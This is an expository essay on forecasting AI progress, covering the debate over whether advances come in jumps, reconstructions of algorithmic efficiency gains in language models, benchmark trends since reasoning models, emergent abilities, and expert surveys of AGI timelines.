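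Hanson says research on innovation finds that most of it consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. The performance of the best locomotive, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Fundamental insights also tend to need many small matching insights before they work, which spreads out their effect. His most concrete evidence comes from citation counts. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks much the same in most fields. Hanson infers that progress in AI research is unlikely to depend unusually heavily on a few large advances.

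Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, disagrees and cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He emphasises that it discarded everything people had learned about the game, played better as a result, and improved very quickly. He thinks this looks much more like his account of AI progress than Hanson's.

Hanson compares one such case to one big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview, he accepts that AlphaGo, an earlier version of the program, was a lump, but one consistent with 70 years of innovation in computing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises a different doubt. Some people regard the ability of a later version, AlphaZero, to play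 several games as a jump, but it would be of little use to forecasters if hardly anyone had previously been trying to build one system for several games.

Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered that if AI research is unusually lumpy, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than those of other fields, which anyone can check.

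The test works only if citations track the size of an advance, but they may instead track its rank. Suppose the best advance in one field is worth a thousand ordinary ones, while the best in another is worth ten. If researchers in both fields cite their best paper fifty times as often as the average one, the citations look identical even though the first field is far lumpier. Hanson has considered this objection and thinks such a coincidence would be surprising. He suggests also looking at the value of patents, which might be a more direct measure.

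Another objection is that small advances can add up to a sudden result. Many of the improvements that led to the atomic bomb came before there was a working bomb, so they had no effect on explosive yield at the time. When they were combined, the yield went from zero to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Even if Hanson is right that most insights are small, a forecaster who watched only the yield would still see an enormous jump.

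Grace explains that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy is about a threshold rather than the jump in explosive power. If each fission in a pile of uranium sets off an average of 0.99 others, the reaction dwindles to almost nothing within a thousand generations, but if it sets off 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold over the same period. Adding a little uranium can push the pile past the threshold. When AI does the research, progress has a similar threshold at a return to research of 1, but crossing it changes the rate of progress before it changes the level of technology. How sudden the result looks on a calendar depends on how long each round of improvement takes. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

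Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, expects people to see it coming when a new technology overtakes an old one. Many groups work on a technology when it is obviously valuable, and in fields with a lot of money most progress has been gradual by most measures. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, people may ignore it until it overtakes the old one, but in a big field they notice and invest well before then. Forecasters can then track the continuous improvement of both approaches and estimate when the new one will pull ahead. Christiano gives solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. He accepts that a technology few people are working on sometimes overtakes the best existing one by surprise, but thinks this accounts for a small share of progress.

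One reply is that an important new idea changes the slope of a trend, so the earlier trend is a poor guide to what follows. Progress over the next year could then be quite predictable even though a new approach might well transform the field within ten years. The amount of warning also depends on how mature a system must be to matter. If an AI system can be dangerous before anyone could sell it, the years spent turning a prototype into a product do not count as warning. Christiano himself notes that a large private project can surprise outsiders because its developers kept quiet about it.

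Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that valuable technologies arrive with long warning. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists began to consider them plausible only around 1939. The United States then spent a total of roughly 1% of one year's national income on them over a few years, and had a working bomb in 1945. Christiano grants there were excellent reasons to expect a jump with nuclear weapons, but says nobody has given comparable reasons for AI.

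AI Impacts examined several reasons to expect a jump from AGI and found none convincing, although it regards the question as open. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Another is that a new kind of technology can start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for instance, was already 40 feet wide, with no history of tiny planes before it. But if the first AGI started high on something important, AI Impacts would expect a jump in older and broader measures too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

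These replies rely on the low rate of jumps in other technologies. When AI Impacts wrote them, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, but the finished investigation found 88. Grace concluded in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

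## Jumps and steady growth in AI since 2012

Image recognition and computer chess, the two AI cases in which AI Impacts found no ten-year jump, each include a famous sudden success. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every rival that year and every team in the two earlier contests mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was three years of progress if the error rate was falling linearly, four if it was falling exponentially, and six if its reciprocal was rising linearly. AI Impacts finds the last two more plausible, since cutting errors from 2% to 1% is probably harder than from 50% to 49%.

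Two years of earlier results are too few to tell which curve is right. The figures also don't show that neural networks then took over the field.

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other, and the top program's rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one notable departure, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, when a new version of the program Rybka and faster computers entered the list together. Two other rating lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped at about that time, so better software explains part of it. Deep Blue's win made the news because a computer had passed the human champion's level, which happens only once even when ratings rise steadily.

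### Taking a language model apart

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined the trend across hundreds of models. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, a halving every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct that total from the gains made by individual inventions.

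They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace parts of a model. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The ratio between two versions' compute is the compute-equivalent gain.

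| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

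These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reversed four improvements to produce a "retro" Transformer, the separate results implied that efficiency would fall by a factor of 3.55, but they measured a fall of only 1.33. An old component can look worse in a modern model than it originally was because the parts around it no longer suit it. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T.

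The total gain over an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, was a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76. The gain implied by the trend is 290 times larger than that.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted the best loss $L$ achieved with compute $C$ to a power law:

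$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The constant 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch from LSTM to Transformer therefore raised the exponent by about a third, while the improvements made since 2017 raised it by less than 5%.

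If two designs have different exponents, no single number describes the advantage of one over the other. Setting their losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the compute used for the newer design:

$$g(C) \propto C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}-1}$$

For the retro Transformer and the LSTM, the exponent is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage was 7.9 at an easier loss target and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, it is about 77.

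Another change that mattered more at larger scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most additional compute go into size. By their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the model about 29 times as large and the data only 3.5 times as large. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each for the same hundredfold increase, and named the model they trained this way Chinchilla. Kaplan's team erred partly because their test models were small. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7 at the $1.3 \times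 10^{22}$ FLOP they take as typical of 2023, and 18 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

At the 2023 level, their full reconstruction is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

or 3,360 before rounding. The 352 is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, and the 3.7 is the Chinchilla correction. The 2.6 covers everything else, including a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, so two changes account for 88%.

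This finding is relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over lumpiness. Progress in training efficiency was extremely lumpy when measured by what each invention eventually contributed, but it looked smooth over time because most of the Transformer's contribution arrived gradually, as developers trained larger models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, illustrates this with a hypothetical field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then makes no further algorithmic changes. Suppose the switch makes training $N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone who measures against LSTMs will report a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, or almost 40% a year, although nobody improved an algorithm after the switch.

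Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their reconstruction. Compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A mixture-of-experts Transformer whose design never changes, trained with compute growing at that rate, seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the historical trend in algorithmic efficiency may therefore count the growth of compute twice, once directly and once as algorithmic progress.

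Some inventions of this kind may reduce performance at small scale. Researchers could therefore discover the invention behind the next large jump years before they can afford a training run large enough to show its benefit.

### How firm the 88% is

The training runs of 2023 used tens of thousands of times as much compute as the largest models in these experiments, so the total depends heavily on the fitted exponents. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured performance at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the total would be between 485 and about 35,900. The total fell by half between versions of the study, while the share from changes that matter more at scale was much more stable. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, with close to 90% from such changes.

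The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, but nobody made a comparable effort for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla part assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

The reconstruction falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The estimate itself could also be too high. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that such estimates could be inflated by about a factor of ten. In that case, the true figure would be nearer 2,200, and the reconstruction would be too high.

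The gains look more evenly spread when measured in money. The forum post compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about \$43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that cost \$73 to train and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The writer guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to the 600-fold saving, better learning algorithms 5, engineering for particular machines 2.5 and better data 8. The writer claims no expertise, and other splits would also fit the total. Still, the estimate shows how a study of loss per FLOP can miss improvements that lower the cost of a useful model.

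### If compute stops growing

Forethought works out what the finding implies if training runs stop getting larger. Using an earlier version of the study, it compares algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 with growing and fixed compute. Efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 when compute grew as it actually did, doubling about every seven months. If compute is instead held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain was only a factor of 155, a doubling about every 13 months.

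Suppose an outcome requires another thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings, while compute stays fixed. If efficiency doubles every seven months, the outcome is a little under six years away. If it doubles every 13 months, the outcome is almost eleven years away. Even the slower rate may be too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the Transformer, and that switch has already happened.

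Mixture-of-experts models could make the dependence on compute even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treat the models' advantage as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one paper that found a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both papers found that the advantage grows with compute.

However, if each level of compute makes new algorithms worth finding, past experience at lower levels is weak evidence of what researchers would find at $10^{32}$ FLOP, and a freeze at that level might leave a great deal to discover. Forethought therefore thinks the finding can make rapid progress at constant compute seem either less or more likely, depending on the rest of a forecaster's model. For a freeze near today's level, the slower rate seems the better starting point because it is at least based on measurements.

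### Reasoning models

The study ends with inventions from 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, the most likely candidate for a jump since then. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI introduced the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute, or about 1.6 years of growth at 4.1-fold a year.

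The Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, shows a similar result. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting non-reasoning models and another to record-setting reasoning models. The record rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7, which was 8.4 points above the non-reasoning line at 134.3. That lead equals about 1.3 years of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By AI Impacts' standard, this is a very small jump, well below even AlexNet's.

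The steeper slope has mattered more. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, which the old line would not have reached until 2029. The lead over the old line had grown from 1.3 years to almost three.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, because a straight line fitted after the fact can make a change look sharper than it was. It fits each curve to the early data, checks how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds more data and repeats the test. On three of four measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the speed-up may have been gradual.

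A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest. WeirdML may show no break because the acceleration is confined to such fields, or because it has only a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a change.

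The timing also allows for other causes. Epoch AI analyzed data going back to December 2021 and found that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It placed the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and such methods cannot date a change to the month. But developers were also increasing reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer during that period, and the index cannot separate the effects of these changes.

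Since the break, the record has risen steadily. All 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 lie within about two points of the fitted line, the equivalent of eight weeks' progress. The line ends in June 2026, and extending it to 3 September gave a score of 165.3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI scored it at 167.

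This steadiness seems to conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled since October 2025. Differences between the tests may explain part of the conflict. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and long autonomous tasks, while Epoch AI's version depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR also counted unreleased models.

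One company can also accelerate while the overall record does not. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best released model gained 8.2 points in the nine months to November 2025, a rate of about 11 a year, and another 12.5 by June 2026, a rate of about 23 a year. Anthropic was catching up during this period, since its best model was three points behind Google's in November and had taken the record by June. The record therefore rose much less than Anthropic's best score.

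### A steady ability and an abrupt score

Scores on individual benchmarks can change far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

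A formula that Epoch AI uses to build its mathematics index explains how such a rise can come from steady improvement. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty and $a$ how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Let $a$ be 1 and $b$ be 0, and let ability rise by one unit a month from −5. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.7% to 12% in the first three months and from 12% to 73% in the next three. If every question in a benchmark has about the same difficulty, the whole score follows this curve. If the difficulties are widely spread, models pass the questions a few at a time and the score climbs more evenly.

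To undo the curve, a forecaster can convert a score $P$ into log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$. This is only approximate for a whole benchmark, but it changes the picture for ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score | Log-odds | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0.5% | −5.3 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 167 |

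In percentage points, progress sped up more than fourfold, from about 5 a month between the first two models to 24 a month between the last two. Most of this apparent acceleration disappears in log-odds, where the rate rose from 0.8 a month to 1.0. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a score near zero makes the log-odds imprecise.

General capability does not fully explain the scores. The index rose by 6.6 points and then by 5.4, while the log-odds rose by 4.5 and then by only 1.4. Some of the early gain may have come from training aimed at this kind of puzzle, which would hardly raise the index.

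Benchmark scores also depend on the software around a model. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the same model scored 99.9% in a different set-up, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information is available to the model during a long game. A forecast about a benchmark score therefore has to specify the set-up as well as the threshold.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps in scores well before reasoning models existed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then improved sharply.

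Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring could make abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 70% of the time succeeds on 3% of the questions. At 90% per symbol it succeeds on 35%, and at 99% it succeeds on 90%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, its performance improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the apparent sudden gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They could also make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

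Later work restored part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tasks models stay at the level of random guessing until their training loss falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The loss falls smoothly, so developers can forecast it, but they still need to know where the threshold lies. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues showed one way to find out, which is to give weaker models extra training on a task so that the improvement appears in them first. They could then predict, in some cases, whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

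Partial credit helps a forecaster see an ability coming while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero, but it does not always measure what users need. A program that is 90% correct may not run at all. If a job has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, the all-or-nothing score is the right one for dating when AI can do the job, and the usefulness of the models really does rise abruptly.

### Releases as steps

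Outsiders can test a model only after its release, so the public record would rise in steps even if a laboratory improved its models every day. If a company's models improve steadily by 14 index points a year, its public score rises by 7 points at a time with a release every six months, or by about 2.3 points with a release every two months, without any jump in the research.

The record on Epoch AI's index did not change for 86 days after Claude Fable 5, until GPT-6 Astra raised it by 4.5 points. The normal trend would have added 3.3 points over that period, and the remaining 1.2 points equal about a month of progress at that rate.

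When labs start releasing models more often, progress also looks faster for a while, because the delay between progress in the lab and its public release shrinks. To reduce such effects, Epoch AI repeated its tests on a version of the data that joins successive records with straight lines and counts each day equally. It still found the acceleration with reasoning models.

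## Asking experts for dates

A forecaster who has no trusted figure for the remaining distance or the speed can ask people in the field when they expect a technology to arrive. Each expert privately converts the path into a date, and the survey organisers collect the answers. Someone who answers "2045" may have extended a trend in benchmark scores, counted the missing insights or relied on a feeling about how hard the remaining problems are.

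A typical survey records experts' dates but not their reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander gives both in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates mainly on METR's time horizons, and AI that speeds up its own development could bring them even closer. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028 or a weakness, such as poor memory, that proves hard to fix. The chance he leaves for dates after 2045 mostly reflects the possibility that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

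### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, it invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 researchers in all. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. Respondents received \$50, and 15% of those invited answered.

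The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimate the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

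Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they combined the answers. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points:

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

This is also the distribution of the wait for $k$ insights that take $\theta$ years each on average, except that $k$ need not be a whole number here. The researchers then averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

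Suppose one respondent gives the median answers from 2023, a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with $k = 1.6$ and $\theta = 15.5$ fits all three closely and gives probabilities for other years, such as 24% within ten years and 82% within 40. A second respondent answers the other form of the question, also with the median answers, 10% within ten years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The average of the two is 17% after ten years, 40% after 20 and 66% after 40, and it passes 50% after roughly 26 years. The actual average, from 1,714 people, passed 50% after 24 years, in 2047.

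The researchers average probabilities rather than years because a few people name extremely distant years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Some of the fitted curves also distort people's answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through each respondent's three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

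### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts received replies from about 10% of the 19,874 addresses, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

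| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 date as 2060, so they describe the change as 13 years. They also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both surveys. The dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Respondents therefore cut about 12 years from their estimate of the time between such tasks and HLMI, the part of AI development they have least experience with.

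The 2042 date was already old when it appeared, because respondents answered in the month the full o1 was released, before most of the progress in reasoning models. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

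Surveying more company researchers would probably have made the date earlier, though not necessarily more accurate. They see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take such jobs. A smaller bias in who answered also seems to have made the published date too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to answer the 2023 survey, and those who did answer expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

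### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this "full automation of labor" was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The most recent date is 56 years later than the one for machines being able to do every task. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks.

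Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science will continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind them of obstacles. They may also picture more physical work, or estimate when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations without automating people's work.

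A smaller change in wording also shifts the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to name years for HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities by fixed dates gave it a 50% chance within 34. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and the published date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

Adamczewski found that experts' probabilities for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The average reaches 50% in 2116 because it lies between these two groups, and few experts in either would have named that year.

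Adamczewski treats the tasks and occupations questions as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. If respondents thought the two questions described different events, however, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski worries that without a combined forecast, readers will pick the result they prefer. Of seven later articles that quoted a date from either question, six gave only the HLMI date and the seventh gave both.

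With differences this large, a survey can't settle whether HLMI is 20 or 50 years away. Changes over time are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date moved 17 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations.

### Other forecasters, other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

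Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An expert who holds both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

FRI also asks the experts to predict what the panel will later conclude. This lets it score questions that have no objective answer, but the results are easy to misread. FRI first presented one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert who is certain that progress will be slower could still answer 23% if he expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

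Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, had much earlier dates in July 2026. Its questions define AI by lists of tests. "Weakly general" AI has to hold a convincing conversation, do well in a school mathematics exam and master an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a harder conversation test and also be able to assemble a model car.

| Forecasters | Milestone | 50% date |
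|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

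Different definitions could explain much of the gap between Metaculus and FRI, since a system might pass every test on Metaculus's list and still be unable to replace most professionals. But they can't explain why AI Impacts' date for HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better than people, is earlier than FRI's date for non-physical occupations. Such machines would presumably meet FRI's standard too, so HLMI should come later. The difference must come from who answered, how the organisers worded the question or how they combined the replies.

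An older survey shows how much these choices matter. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human, and report a 50% date between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts asked about a harder milestone. Its respondents gave 2061 three years later, and have since returned to the 2040 to 2050 range.

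A Cybernews poll in October 2026 produced the earliest dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the 103 AI researchers polled, 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll described AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to show that researchers' opinions have moved this far since 2024.

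### How past forecasts have fared

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts', and people tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record".

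AI Impacts' latest survey put HLMI 18 years away, which is within that suspicious range. But the wait that respondents forecast fell by 27 years in the eight years from 2016 to 2024, so they have not always placed HLMI the same number of years ahead.

Some forecasts for narrower milestones can already be checked. Respondents to the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026. Language models were arguably doing so by 2023. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050.

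In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If any of the proofs is good enough for a top journal, the milestone forecast for 2045 came about 19 years early. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. OpenAI also used the model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium problem.

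Respondents expected AI to reach another research milestone, writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, in 2042. It has not clearly done so yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

One early arrival does not discredit a 50% date, because about half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates. A fair test would count all 39 tasks in the survey, including slow ones such as wiring a new house, which respondents expected in 2040. The mathematics forecast still looks poor, since an event given even odds of happening within 22 years should rarely happen within three. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) similarly concludes from recent benchmark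 results that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

Non-experts may be making worse forecasts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of FRI's questions. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

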